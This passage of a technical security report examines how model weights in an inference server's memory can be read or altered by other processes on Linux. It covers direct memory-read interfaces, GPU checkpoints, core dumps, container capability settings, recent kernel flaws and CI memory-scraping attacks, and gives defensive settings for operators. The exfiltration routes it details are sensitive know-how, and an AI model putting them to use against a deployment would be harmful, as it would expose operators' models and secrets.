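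Both process_vm_readv and /proc/pid/mem should therefore be able to read managed memory, although this was deduced from the code and not tested. The kernel would call the fault handler, which would normally move the page to host memory, and the kernel would then copy it. A test routine in the same file supports this. It pins a page that, according to a comment, may be in managed memory, and allows for the fault handler to run.

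Such a read would probably slow the worker down, since the GPU would have to fetch the pages again. A core file from gcore would normally leave out managed memory, because the driver accepts only shared mappings of its device file and the default core dump filter excludes those.

PyTorch normally keeps weights in ordinary device memory, so this mainly applies to servers that use managed memory to run a model too large for the GPU's memory.

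Some machines integrate CPU and GPU memory more closely. In NVIDIA's Grace Hopper systems, the GPU can use a process's CPU page tables, and Linux can manage the GPU's memory as additional main memory. AMD's MI300A has a single physical memory for both processors. The kernel still finds pages through the process's CPU page tables, so all four interfaces should be able to read weights in an ordinary memory allocation, even if they are stored in memory physically next to the GPU. The interfaces should not be able to read weights in a GPU-specific allocation that the CPU page tables don't include.

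| Where the weights are | process_vm_readv | /proc/pid/mem and ptrace | gcore, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous host memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mapped model file | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Managed memory | Yes (deduced) | Yes (deduced) | Usually not (deduced) |
| Device memory mapped for the CPU, without page records | No | Only if the driver supplies an access function | No |
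| Device memory not mapped for the CPU | No | No | No |
| Host copy made by a GPU checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How a GPU checkpoint moves weights into host memory

A GPU checkpoint suspends a GPU program and copies its device memory elsewhere so that the program can resume later. Operators use checkpoints to start large models quickly or to free a GPU for other work. NVIDIA's tool for this is cuda-checkpoint, and NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU* describes four steps:

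1. The driver blocks CUDA calls that would affect the GPU.
2. The GPU finishes the work it already has.
3. The driver copies the device memory into host memory that it allocates for the purpose.
4. The driver releases the GPU.

The worker's CPU threads keep running, but they may have to wait if they make a CUDA call.

In *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts* (2026), Finn of Doubleword, a company that runs AI models, examined what happens to the process. Finn used a small test program that kept a counter in GPU memory.

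| | Running | CUDA calls blocked | After the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous memory in use | 12,860 kB | 12,860 kB | 420,812 kB |
| Mappings of NVIDIA device files | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| Open NVIDIA device files | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Listed by nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's monitoring tool | Yes | Yes | No |

Nearly all the increase came from one new mapping of about 398 MiB. The program had been using 388 MiB of device memory, and the remaining 10 MiB or so appeared to be the driver's data. Finn found both the counter and the program's GPU instructions in the mapping.

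The copy is ordinary anonymous memory, so a caller with attach-level permission can read it like any other. Finn also changed the counter through /proc/pid/mem, and after the program resumed, the GPU continued counting from the new value. A caller with the same access to a suspended worker could alter its weights as well as copy them.

#### How long a checkpoint takes

On a machine with an RTX 4090 GPU, Finn's checkpoint of 8,578 MiB took 2.75 seconds, or about 3 GiB/s. Allocating the host memory took about three quarters of that time, because the kernel clears every new page before a process can use it. With larger pages and a buffer prepared in advance, the same checkpoint took 0.54 seconds.

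*CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) reports a slower result on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Checkpointing a GPT-2 XL training program that used about 58 GB of GPU memory took 28 seconds on average.

A checkpoint copies all the device memory that a worker has allocated, and inference servers usually reserve most of the GPU's memory for a cache of requests in progress. In the 70-billion-parameter example, each worker has 35 GB of weights but might reserve 72 GB of an 80 GB GPU. The table applies the measured rates to both amounts.

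| Measurement | Rate | 35 GB | 72 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoyanov and colleagues, H100 | 2.1 GB/s | 17 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Finn, standard settings | 3.3 GB/s | 11 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Finn, faster memory allocation | 16.7 GB/s | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |

Checkpointing all four workers at once would need 288 GB of free host memory at 72 GB each.

A checkpoint is much easier to notice than a direct memory read. The worker stops producing tokens and disappears from nvidia-smi while its process is still running, and its host memory use rises by tens of gigabytes. An operator who doesn't use checkpoints can set an alert for that combination.

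#### What cannot be checkpointed

According to NVIDIA's 2024 description, the tool does not support managed memory or GPU memory shared between processes, and it does not try to keep the process in a good state after an error. A failed attempt could therefore disable a worker. The *README.md* for CRIU's CUDA plugin also lists managed memory as unsupported, along with two features for dividing a GPU among several programs.

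These exclusions affect models that run on several GPUs, because their workers often share GPU memory to exchange results. Stoyanov and colleagues found that cuda-checkpoint did not support NCCL, the NVIDIA library that many servers use for this exchange. In 2026 Photoroom still used checkpoints only for models that fit on one GPU. Checkpointing the four workers in the example would therefore probably fail unless the server first released its shared memory. NVIDIA plans to support models on several GPUs in its serving software, so this protection may not last.

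Checkpointing also fails in NVIDIA's confidential computing mode. A user reports the error "operation not supported" in *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The reply treats support as a feature request, so this could change too.

### Mapping a worker's GPU memory onto another process's GPUs

A newer option avoids host memory. NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing*, part of the CUDA driver documentation, describes a checkpoint in which the driver maps all the target's GPU memory onto the GPUs of the process that requested the checkpoint. That process can copy the data to any destination, and it notifies the driver when it has finished.

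The option exists so that software can save checkpoints to storage of its choice. It also lets one process receive another's weights without using ptrace, process_vm_readv, /proc/pid/mem or gcore. The caller needs access to every GPU that the target uses. It must have initialised CUDA and hold an active CUDA context (the driver's record of a program's work on a GPU) on each one. The driver must first block the target's CUDA calls, so the server stalls as it does during an ordinary checkpoint.

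### Which permission check applies to a checkpoint request

NVIDIA doesn't state who may checkpoint another process, whether it belongs to the same user or a different one. None of the errors it lists for the checkpoint function covers a caller without permission.

Finn's observations of the cuda-checkpoint tool give a partial answer. The tool sends a request to a thread that the CUDA driver started inside the target, and that thread, not the tool, reads the device memory. The tool sends the request over a channel it opens through the target's /proc/pid/fd directory. According to Linux man-pages, the kernel protects the links in that directory with a read-level check.

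The following conclusions are deductions from those two facts:

- **Yama doesn't block the request**, even in mode 3, because it restricts only attach-level checks.
- **A same-user caller can normally make the request** if the worker is dumpable.
- **Making the worker non-dumpable should block it** for a same-user caller without CAP_SYS_PTRACE, and so should a Landlock domain that excludes the worker, since both also apply at the read level.

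The closed part of NVIDIA's driver could make further checks that Finn did not observe, so an operator should test these conclusions on the driver version in use.

For an ordinary checkpoint, Yama still restricts which processes can read the weights once they are in host memory. If ptrace_scope is 1, an unrelated service running under the worker's account could probably suspend the worker and cause its weights to move there, but Yama would stop the service from reading them. The API server in the earlier example is an ancestor of the workers, so it would pass both checks.

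The option that maps GPU memory onto the caller's GPUs may not have that second barrier, because the caller would read the weights through its own GPUs and would not need attach-level permission afterwards. If the driver handles this kind of request like an ordinary checkpoint, Yama would not protect the weights. Finn tested only ordinary checkpoints, so this deduction is the less certain one. Until someone tests it, operators have good reason to keep services that don't need a GPU from accessing the GPU device files, particularly those that run under the workers' account.

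The permission rules are stricter for a full checkpoint with CRIU. CRIU stops the target's threads with ptrace, which requires attach-level permission, so Yama applies. According to its manual, CRIU also needs either CAP_SYS_ADMIN or CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE when it runs without root.

According to Stoyanov and colleagues, AMD's driver accepts requests to checkpoint GPU state only from the process that opened its device file, and it requires one of the same two capabilities. A request from an ordinary process running as the same user therefore fails, whatever the value of ptrace_scope.

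### What checkpoint images contain

A checkpoint that stays in host memory disappears when the process exits. CRIU can instead write the whole process to a set of files, called an image, that another machine can use to restore it.

Stoyanov and colleagues built the GPU support that CRIU has included since version 4.0. On NVIDIA GPUs, the driver first copies device memory into host memory, and CRIU then saves it with the rest of the process. On AMD GPUs, the plugin writes the GPU state directly to files. In tests on nine models, GPU memory made up 82 to 97 percent of the checkpoint image.

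| Model in training, on one H100 | Image size | Share from GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 55.9 GB | 97% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.1 GB | 96% |

These images are much larger than the weights. The Llama model's weights take up only 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, and the rest of its image is mostly data that training needs. The full checkpoint took 77 seconds, including 47 seconds of writing to disk.

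Serving platforms now use such images routinely. Photoroom loads a model once, saves the running process, and restores that image each time it needs another copy of the server. A restore takes 45 to 65 seconds, compared with about 220 for a normal start. Each image is around 60 GB and includes the GPU memory of a fully loaded model. Photoroom keeps the images on a shared volume so any suitable machine in its fleet can use them.

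Such an image lasts much longer than the core file from a single crash. Photoroom makes a new one only when the model, driver, GPU type or another dependency changes. Until then, anyone who can read the volume may be able to copy the weights without access to a running worker. The image also preserves whatever else the process had in memory at startup. Photoroom found that restored servers sent monitoring data to the wrong machine because the image had preserved an old network address. An access token would be preserved in the same way, so loading tokens after the restore, where possible, keeps them out of the image.

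Photoroom's system uses part of NVIDIA's Dynamo Snapshot, which provides a program on each machine to create and restore images. According to NVIDIA's *snapshot agent*, this program runs in privileged mode, which removes most of the barriers around a container. The example in NVIDIA's *ChReK Standalone Usage Guide* also makes the model's container privileged and gives it CAP_SYS_PTRACE. An attacker who took over a server configured this way would have far more access than one in vLLM's default container. An operator can limit the exposure by creating images on a separate machine that doesn't accept user requests.

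### GPU core dumps

The core files described earlier contain only host memory. The CUDA driver can also write a GPU core dump when a program on the GPU fails. This is off by default, and engineers usually turn it on by setting an environment variable when they start the server.

A full GPU core dump contains the state of the GPU's threads and the contents of its memory, including the global memory where a server keeps its weights. The driver's lightweight mode (CUDA_ENABLE_LIGHTWEIGHT_COREDUMP) leaves out the memory contents but still records where the program failed. Operators who need these dumps in production should use that mode where possible.

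As with gcore, setting RLIMIT_CORE to 0 doesn't prevent a GPU core dump, because the CUDA driver writes it as an ordinary file. The coredump_filter setting doesn't apply to it either. The operator also has to check the worker's environment variables and protect any dump file as carefully as the model.

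## Why inference hosts allow these reads

Operators can't block all cross-process memory access without breaking legitimate software. Engineers use profilers such as py-spy to find out why a server is slow, and debuggers to find out why it has stopped. Some libraries also need this access to move data between workers, and the checkpoint tools in the previous section need it too. All the programs below must pass the attach-level check.

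| Program | Interface | What fails without permission |
|---|---|---|
| py-spy, a profiler for Python | process_vm_readv, with ptrace to pause the target | Profiling a process that is already running |
| Python 3.14's remote debugging | Reads and writes of the target's memory | Attaching a debugger to a running process |
| Python 3.15's sampling profiler | process_vm_readv or ptrace | Profiling a process that is already running |
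| Open MPI and UCX, message-passing libraries | process_vm_readv | Direct copies between processes, though slower methods still work |
| PyTorch with expandable memory segments | pidfd_getfd | Sharing GPU memory between processes |

### Profilers

The profiler py-spy shows where a Python program spends its time. It finds the interpreter's records in the program's memory and reads them repeatedly to work out which function each thread is running. It normally pauses the program for each sample. Its nonblocking option avoids the pause, but some samples then fail because the records change while py-spy is reading them. It can also print the local variables of each function, which on an API server could include users' prompts.

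If ptrace_scope is 1, py-spy needs root or CAP_SYS_PTRACE to attach to most running processes. It needs neither to profile a program it starts itself, because it is then the program's parent, but this rarely helps with a server that has slowed down after running for days.

Python 3.15 includes a sampling profiler named Tachyon. According to Python's *profiling.sampling*, Tachyon by default takes about 10,000 samples a second for 10 seconds, and it never pauses the target. On Linux it typically needs root, CAP_SYS_PTRACE or a lower ptrace_scope. The documentation includes a command that sets ptrace_scope to 0 for the whole machine.

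A profiler reads only a small amount of memory for each sample, but the kernel doesn't limit the profiler to the interpreter's records. The same permission would let it copy a 35 GB shard from host memory.

### Remote debugging in Python

*PEP 768* (Galindo Salgado, Wozniski and Stojanovic, 2024) proposed a standard way for debuggers to attach to a running Python process. Python's developers accepted the proposal on March 17, 2025, and it became part of Python 3.14. To run a Python file in the target process, the debugger writes a request into that process's memory, and the interpreter runs the file when it next reaches a safe point.

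The file runs inside the worker and can use the worker's GPU access, so keeping the weights only in device memory doesn't protect them from a caller with this permission. Such a caller could already control the worker through ptrace, and Python's interface only makes this easier. An operator can turn the interface off by setting the environment variable PYTHON_DISABLE_REMOTE_DEBUG before the server starts, but this doesn't prevent direct memory reads.

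Python's *Remote debugging attachment protocol* requires CAP_SYS_PTRACE "or equivalent privileges" on Linux. For containers, it recommends adding the capability or using Docker's --privileged option, which grants every capability and turns off most of Docker's other restrictions. But when ptrace_scope is 0, the kernel normally requires no capability for a debugger that runs as the same user as a dumpable worker. An operator who follows Python's documentation may therefore grant more privileges than the debugger needs.

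### Message-passing libraries

Open MPI and UCX can use process_vm_readv to send large messages between processes on one machine. Open MPI implements the MPI standard, and UCX is a lower-level library that MPI and other software can use. Some inference servers depend on such libraries. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, for example, can run its GPU workers as MPI processes. If direct copies aren't available, the libraries can copy messages through shared memory instead, which is somewhat slower.

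MPI workers are usually siblings, and Yama's mode 1 would stop them from reading one another's memory. When Open MPI sets up direct copies and ptrace_scope isn't 0, each process makes the PR_SET_PTRACER_ANY request described earlier, which cancels mode 1's protection for that process. An operator who relies on mode 1 should check whether the workers load Open MPI.

### Sharing GPU memory in PyTorch

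PyTorch can let one process use GPU memory that another has allocated, without copying the data. When the expandable_segments setting is on, PyTorch normally represents this shared memory as a file descriptor. The setting reduces wasted GPU memory by letting existing allocations grow. The receiving process gets its own copy of the descriptor through pidfd_getfd, a system call added in Linux 5.6.

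The kernel makes the attach-level check for both pidfd_getfd and process_vm_readv with the caller's real credentials. pidfd_getfd works on any file the target has open, so a process permitted to use it to share GPU memory can also access the target's open model files and network connections.

If the kernel denies the pidfd_getfd call, PyTorch reports an error and the processes can't share the GPU memory. This can happen between sibling workers in Yama's mode 1. Turning expandable_segments off usually avoids the problem, because PyTorch then shares GPU memory without that call.

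### Docker's defaults

Docker removes CAP_SYS_PTRACE from containers by default because, according to its documentation, tracing arbitrary processes "could leak a lot of information on the host". Docker also applies a seccomp filter that blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls, and recommends against changing it. The filter blocks ptrace only on kernels older than 4.8, where a process could use ptrace to bypass seccomp.

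clubby789's *Enable process_vm_readv and process_vm_writev for kernel > 4.8* changed Docker's filter to allow process_vm_readv wherever it allows ptrace. The same rule is in Google's copy of the code for containerd, which runs containers for Docker and Kubernetes. Docker's documentation still lists the call as blocked, and py-spy's documentation gives this block as the reason for permission errors in containers, but both are out of date for current versions.

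On a modern kernel, Docker's default filter doesn't stop a hijacked API server from reading the memory of workers that run as the same user in the same container.

Docker's filter blocks pidfd_getfd unless the operator adds CAP_SYS_PTRACE, according to the copy of Docker's code in Google's Fuchsia operating system project. Two PyTorch workers in a default container may therefore fail to share GPU memory even when the kernel's own check would allow it.

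Adding the CAP_SYS_PTRACE capability to a container can give its processes power over other users' processes, and it also makes Docker's system-call filter allow more calls, including pidfd_getfd. Docker's developers linked the two so that people who needed a debugger wouldn't turn off the whole filter. jvns.ca's *why strace doesnt work in docker* (2020) uses this link to explain why adding the capability made the tracing tool strace work, although strace doesn't need it to trace a process of the same user.

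containerd decides which calls to allow from the container's bounding set, the capabilities its processes could acquire. If the server runs under an unprivileged account, adding CAP_SYS_PTRACE normally opens the filter without giving the server's processes the capability itself. In a container that runs as root, the processes normally get both.

### Published launch commands

Several official launch commands, mainly those for AMD and Intel GPUs, relax Docker's defaults. In the table, "off" means the command disables the seccomp filter.

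| Launch command | CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Seccomp filter | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM on NVIDIA GPUs | No | Default | Page mentions vLLM 0.26.0 |
| vLLM on AMD GPUs | Yes | Off | Same page |
| vLLM on Intel GPUs | Yes, through --privileged | Off | Same page |
| AMD's own vLLM image | Yes | Off | ROCm 7.13.0, with packages dated May 14, 2026 |
| AMD's general Docker instructions | No | Off, but optional | July 15, 2026 |
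| SGLang on NVIDIA GPUs | No | Default | Undated |
| SGLang on AMD GPUs | Yes | Off | Page mentions SGLang 0.5.9 |
| NVIDIA's Nsight Systems profiler | Yes, through --privileged | Off | Version 2025.6.1 |

Neither vLLM nor AMD's *vLLM inference and serving on ROCm* explains why the server needs CAP_SYS_PTRACE on AMD GPUs. AMD's general instructions for its ROCm GPU software, *Run ROCm Docker containers* (2026), leave the capability out, which suggests that ordinary GPU access doesn't require it. They describe turning off the filter as optional and recommend it for programs that use numactl to choose their processors and memory.

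AMD's *vLLM inference* (February 25, 2026) recommends vLLM's own documentation for deployment. An operator who copies the command for AMD GPUs from that documentation grants CAP_SYS_PTRACE to a production server, perhaps without intending to debug it.

SGLang is another open-source inference server. Its command for AMD GPUs uses --privileged, adds CAP_SYS_PTRACE and disables the filter. According to SGLang's *AMD GPUs*, only servers that use RDMA, which transfers data directly between machines' memory, need --privileged. Without it, the command still includes the other two settings. SGLang's command for NVIDIA GPUs has none of the three.

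#### NVIDIA's profilers

NVIDIA runs its Nsight Systems container with --privileged. For access to GPU performance counters, which measure how a program uses the GPU, NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* recommends adding CAP_SYS_ADMIN to the container. Since driver R565, the narrower CAP_PERFMON also gives access to the counters. Unlike CAP_SYS_PTRACE, neither capability overrides the attach-level check, but CAP_SYS_ADMIN gives a container many other powers over the machine.

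In the NVIDIA forum thread *Nsys CUDA Trace Empty in AI Workbench Container on DGX Spark GB10*, one poster replied that a trace showed no GPU activity because CAP_SYS_PTRACE was missing. This is one person's diagnosis of one machine, so an operator should first test whether the profiler works without the capability.

#### Kubernetes

Kubernetes also leaves CAP_SYS_PTRACE out by default. Ray is a system for distributing Python programs across machines, and its *Profiling with py-spy* tells users to add the capability to both the head and worker pods, which are groups of containers that Kubernetes runs together. It also notes that the "baseline" and "restricted" levels of Kubernetes' Pod Security Standards forbid this, so a cluster that enforces either level will reject the change.

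CoreWeave, which rents out cloud GPUs, tells customers in *Profile Python applications on SUNK* to add CAP_SYS_PTRACE to the application's pod and also to set ptrace_scope to 0 on the machines. Changing ptrace_scope affects every container on each machine, including those nobody is profiling. It may also be unnecessary, because a profiler that actually holds CAP_SYS_PTRACE over the target already passes Yama's mode 1. The guide also changes perf_event_paranoid to give ordinary users broad access to the kernel's performance monitoring.

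### What a grant exposes

Suppose an operator runs the 70-billion-parameter model with vLLM's AMD command, in a container where every process runs as root. Even without CAP_SYS_PTRACE, the API server could read the workers' memory because they run as the same user. With it, the server could read that memory even if the operator made the workers non-dumpable, moved them to another account or set ptrace_scope to 2. A permission meant for debugging would therefore let a hijacked API server bypass several defences, at least for any weights in host memory.

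The capability is also hard to grant temporarily. An operator has to restart a Docker container to add it, and changing a Kubernetes deployment replaces its pods. Either step could clear the fault an engineer wants to investigate, so operators have a reason to grant the capability in advance and leave it in place.

Namespaces limit which processes the permission covers. None of vLLM's documented commands share the host's PID namespace, its set of process numbers, so the API server normally has no number with which to target a worker in another container. An intruder in a container run with --privileged may be able to get around this limit.

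Monitoring tools sometimes need a pod's containers to share a PID namespace. stracectl, a small tracing tool for Kubernetes, runs in a separate container beside the application and needs the shared namespace, CAP_SYS_PTRACE and a disabled seccomp filter. An attacker who took over that container could read any weights in the inference server's host memory, even if the server's own container had no extra permissions. py-spy can run on the host instead, so the pod needs neither the shared namespace nor the extra capability.

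## Kernel flaws in the check and recorded attacks

A kernel flaw can let a caller past the ptrace access check even if no operator has given it access. In May 2026, the kernel developers fixed one such flaw, which let ordinary users become root on several common distributions. In a large attack on build machines in March 2025, the script that stole secrets from process memory didn't need a flaw like this because it already ran as root.

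### CVE-2026-46333: the skipped dumpable test

CVE-2026-46333 was a logic error in the dumpable test. The kernel used to store a process's dumpable value with its address space. An exiting process gives up its address space slightly before it closes its files, so for a moment it has open files but no dumpable value. The kernel applied the test only to processes with an address space and treated the others as having passed.

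A caller still had to match the target's user and group IDs, so the flaw mainly exposed processes that had started with extra privileges and then switched to the caller's IDs. The dumpable test is meant to protect these processes. Qualys' *Logic bug in the Linux kernel's __ptrace_may_access() function* (2026) shows that a caller could copy such a process's open files with pidfd_getfd, the call that PyTorch uses to share GPU memory. The caller could then read a file it had no permission to open, such as the system's list of password hashes.

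The flaw did not itself expose any process's memory, because the kernel skipped the test only once the memory was gone, but it put weights at risk indirectly. The kernel correctly stops a process running under an unrelated account from reading a worker's memory. If that process used the flaw to become root, it could read the worker's host memory, including any weights there, without another flaw.

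Qualys traces the error to an earlier security fix, the November 2016 *mm* commit described earlier, which stopped users from reading program files they were only allowed to run. The commit first appeared in Linux 4.10, but the developers also added it to older kernels. OSV, a public vulnerability database, lists affected releases in the 3.16, 4.4, 4.8 and 4.9 series.

#### What the exploits achieved

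Qualys wrote four exploits, each using a different privileged program, and tested them on default installations.

| Program | What the attacker gains | Systems on which the exploit worked |
|---|---|---|
| chage | Password hashes | Debian 13, Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04, Fedora 43 and 44 |
| ssh-keysign | The machine's private SSH keys | Debian 13, Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04 |
| pkexec | Commands as root | Debian 13, Ubuntu Desktop 24.04 and 26.04, Fedora Workstation 43 and 44 |
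| accounts-daemon | Commands as root | Debian 13, Fedora Workstation 43 and 44 |

The two exploits that give root directly are less likely to work on an inference server because both use programs that come mainly with desktop systems. The pkexec exploit also needs a user to be logged in at the machine itself. The other two exploits expose password hashes, which an attacker has to crack before using, and the machine's SSH keys, which let an attacker impersonate the machine but not log in to it. However, Qualys did not search exhaustively for vulnerable programs, so a server may have others.

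All four exploits depend on pidfd_getfd, which Docker's default filter blocks, so a hijacked API server in a default container should not have been able to use them. But the vLLM and SGLang launch commands for AMD GPUs turn that filter off.

#### Horn's patch and the eventual fix

Jann Horn had described the problem more than five years earlier in *mm and ptrace* (2020), warning that someone might be able to steal open files from an exiting process that dumpability was supposed to protect. Horn considered three remedies. The kernel could refuse all access to processes without memory, but this would restrict the inspection of dead processes through /proc. It could store the dumpable value elsewhere, but would then have to keep it consistent across threads. Horn preferred the third, which was to keep the kernel's record of the address space, but not the memory itself, until the process was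 completely gone.

The developers did not adopt the patch. When Horn and Brauner revived it in May 2026, Brauner noted that the original had described the same kind of bug but "never got anywhere".

Torvalds had by then fixed the flaw in a simpler way. Canepa (2026) reproduces the change for Ubuntu in *ptrace*. When a process releases its memory, the kernel now saves one bit recording whether the process was dumpable. If it wasn't, a caller needs CAP_SYS_PTRACE in the machine's initial user namespace to pass the check.

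This closed the hole but was too strict for some containers. A tool with CAP_SYS_PTRACE only in a container's own user namespace could no longer read the exit status of a finished non-dumpable process there, or open its namespaces. The separate structure described earlier, from *kernel task_exec_state* (Brauner, 2026), corrects this because it also keeps the user namespace. Horn thought such storage too awkward in 2020, but Brauner's version avoids the difficulty because the threads of a process share one record.

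#### Exploits before the updates

Qualys reported the flaw privately on May 11, 2026, and Torvalds published the fix on May 14. According to Qualys, two exploits were public later the same day. Someone had worked out the flaw from the fix before the distributions could package it. Qualys delayed its full advisory until May 20 to give the distributions time, and by July 3 Red Hat had released fixes for RHEL 8, 9 and 10.

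#### Why ptrace_scope 2 blocked the public exploits

The kernel skipped only the dumpable test and still called Yama. In mode 2, Yama blocked an ordinary user's pidfd_getfd call even when the rest of the access check had wrongly allowed it.

David Gonzalez (2026) confirmed this on the oss-security mailing list. The exploit obtained the password file at first, but failed repeatedly after Gonzalez raised ptrace_scope to 2 and then to 3. On a machine without Yama, Gonzalez also blocked the exploit with Tetragon, a monitoring tool that can apply its own rule at the same point in the kernel.

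Mode 1 blocked only the accounts-daemon exploit, so that exploit did not work on Ubuntu. The attacker starts the other three programs and therefore counts as their parent, but accounts-daemon is an already running service.

Red Hat recommends the kernel update as the only complete remedy, because other ways to exploit the flaw may exist. Horn's original patch, *ptrace* (2020), identifies one possible route through the links in /proc/pid/fd, which Yama doesn't protect in any mode.

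### CVE-2026-64371: a race with a new program

CVE-2026-64371 is a race condition. When a caller reads certain files in /proc, the kernel checks whether the caller may inspect the target, then collects the information. Between those steps, the target could start a more privileged program, such as passwd. The kernel might then return information about that program, having checked the caller's access only to the original one.

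Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64371 kernel* (2026) reproduces the kernel's description of the flaw, which lists six functions with this problem. They provide a process's status file, the name of the kernel function it is waiting in, the directory of its mapped files, and the links to its namespaces. The fix makes most of them hold a lock called exec_update_lock during both steps. A process needs the same lock to switch to a new program, so it can no longer switch between the two steps. The others now use mm_access, a kernel routine that takes the lock itself.

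Both process_vm_readv and /proc/pid/mem already used mm_access, so this flaw did not let a caller copy memory through them. Horn explained to other developers that the flaw could mostly reveal information such as the layout of a privileged program's address space. That layout can help an attacker exploit a separate bug in the program.

Horn submitted the fix on May 18, four days after the fix for CVE-2026-46333, in a pair of patches titled *proc* (2026). The second patch fixes CVE-2026-64375, a similar race in the links to a process's open files, which Horn considered the worst case. Some programs keep private data in an in-memory file with no access restrictions of its own. A caller that won the race might be able to read and change such a file belonging to a privileged program.

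There is less evidence for the two flaws than for CVE-2026-46333. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64375* (2026) rates the severity of the second at 7.8 out of 10, on the grounds that changing a trusted file could lead to root access. But Horn had not tested the attack and did not know whether any program of the relevant kind uses these files. Brauner described the problems as "mostly info leaks". In October 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation of CVE-2026-64375.

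A GPU worker that is already serving requests doesn't normally start privileged programs, so neither race is likely to affect it, but a problem at startup is more plausible. Horn also wanted to protect a non-dumpable process that replaces itself with an ordinary, dumpable program. For example, a launcher might make itself non-dumpable, decrypt the model files with a key, and then replace itself with the inference server. Another process under the same account might have been able to learn the launcher's address layout or reach a file that the kernel was about to close.

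Horn's patches fix only the easier cases in /proc. Eric Biederman, another kernel developer, questioned whether adding the lock was enough to close these races and worried that using it more widely could make processes block one another.

#### Kernel versions with the fixes

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64371* (2026) lists the flaw as present since Linux 2.6.30, released in 2009. The version numbers show that updating for the May flaw alone did not fix this one.

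| Kernel series | First release with the CVE-2026-46333 fix | First release with the CVE-2026-64371 fix |
|---|---|---|
| 5.10 | 5.10.256 | 5.10.261 |
| 5.15 | 5.15.207 | 5.15.212 |
| 6.1 | 6.1.173 | 6.1.178 |
| 6.6 | 6.6.139 | 6.6.145 |
| 6.12 | 6.12.89 | 6.12.97 |
| 6.18 | 6.18.31 | 6.18.40 |
| 7.0 | 7.0.8 | None listed |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1.4 |

The releases in the last column also fix CVE-2026-64375. The version numbers apply to the standard kernel. Distributions often add fixes to an older version without changing its main number, so operators who use a distribution's kernel should check that distribution's security notices.

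### Earlier flaws

An older flaw, CVE-2012-0056, also involved a process whose privileges changed. Linux 2.6.39 allowed writes to /proc/pid/mem again, but a weak permission check let an ordinary user gain root by tricking a privileged program into overwriting its own memory.

Horn found CVE-2019-13272, a flaw in PTRACE_TRACEME, the request a process makes to have its parent trace it. The kernel could record the wrong process's credentials for the tracing relationship, and a user could exploit this to become root.

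### Attacks that read process memory

Several recent attacks read process memory on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as building and testing code. On each machine that runs these jobs, a process called Runner.Worker manages the job and holds its secrets, which may include passwords and access tokens.

#### tj-actions, March 2025

Many projects used tj-actions/changed-files, a small add-on that lists the files a proposed change affects. According to OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), attackers altered the add-on to run a script on the build machine. The script searched Runner.Worker's memory for secrets and printed them in the job's log, which anyone could read if the project's logs were public.

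The script ran with root privileges through sudo, so it did not need a flaw like CVE-2026-46333, and neither making the target non-dumpable nor setting ptrace_scope to 2 would normally have stopped the read.

The malicious version of the add-on was active on March 14 and 15. More than 23,000 repositories used the add-on, and the advisory describes them all as affected. A later analysis by Endor Labs, cited by the security company Centripetal, found leaked secrets in only 218.

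The stolen secrets included access keys, private RSA keys, and tokens for GitHub and npm (a public registry of JavaScript packages), according to CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025). CISA says the attackers may have got in through an earlier compromise of another add-on, reviewdog/action-setup.

#### Trivy and TanStack

In March 2026, attackers used the same approach against Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. GCVE's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials to publish a malicious release and replace 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub add-on. The malicious add-on was available for about 12 hours.

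Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* confirms that the malware copied Runner.Worker's memory through /proc/pid/mem. The malware also searched more than 50 locations on disk for credentials. It did both before the real scan ran, so a completed scan did not show that the job was safe. Snyk attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP and traces the stolen credentials to an earlier compromise on March 1. Aqua Security reports that the attacker regained access after the first attempt to shut them out and published more malicious versions on March 22.

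A later attack on TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, shows why an attacker would read memory instead of searching files. Appwrite, summarising TanStack's account, reports that the malicious code read Runner.Worker's /proc/pid/maps and then its /proc/pid/mem to find a token. The attacker used this token to publish packages to npm under TanStack's name.

#### From credentials to weights

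These attacks took credentials, not model weights. A token is short enough to print in a log, but stealing a 35 GB shard requires a fast connection and somewhere to store it. The attacks therefore show that criminals use /proc/pid/mem in practice, but not that they can copy a large model off the machine.

The same attacks could still expose the weights if a build job holds a token for the model's storage. A thief who obtains a token for publishing the server's container image could instead add malicious code that runs inside the workers.

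*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik et al., 2024) describes a forensic method for recovering models that may have been tampered with after deployment. The method finds TensorFlow and PyTorch data structures in images of host and GPU memory and uses them to rebuild the model. The researchers recovered 30 models and got them running again. Someone who has copied all of a worker's memory may therefore be able to rebuild the model without its original files, though the method starts from a memory image and the paper does not test how a thief would get one.

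## How to restrict the interfaces, and what root can still do

On the example server, the two main callers an operator has to plan for are a hijacked API server, which runs as the same user as the workers, and a process with root's powers. Several ordinary settings stop the API server, but root is much harder to stop because it can undo most of them.

### A separate account for the workers

If the workers run under their own user ID, the API server fails the ID comparison in the ptrace access check. The kernel then denies the server both levels of access, so it can't read the workers' memory, lists of mappings or environment variables. Any other service that stays on the old account also fails the check.

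This doesn't stop a caller that has CAP_SYS_PTRACE or can switch to the workers' account, so the API server has to run without CAP_SYS_PTRACE, CAP_SETUID and CAP_SETGID.

The main drawback is setup work. vLLM's launch command starts all six processes as one user, so the operator needs another way to start the API server. Both accounts also need access to the sockets that connect it to the engine core. The engine core still parses messages from the API server, and a flaw in the parsing code could let an attacker into the workers' account. The API server's account also must not be able to change the Python files that the workers load, because code running inside a worker can read its memory without any of the four interfaces.

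### Taking CAP_SYS_PTRACE away from other processes

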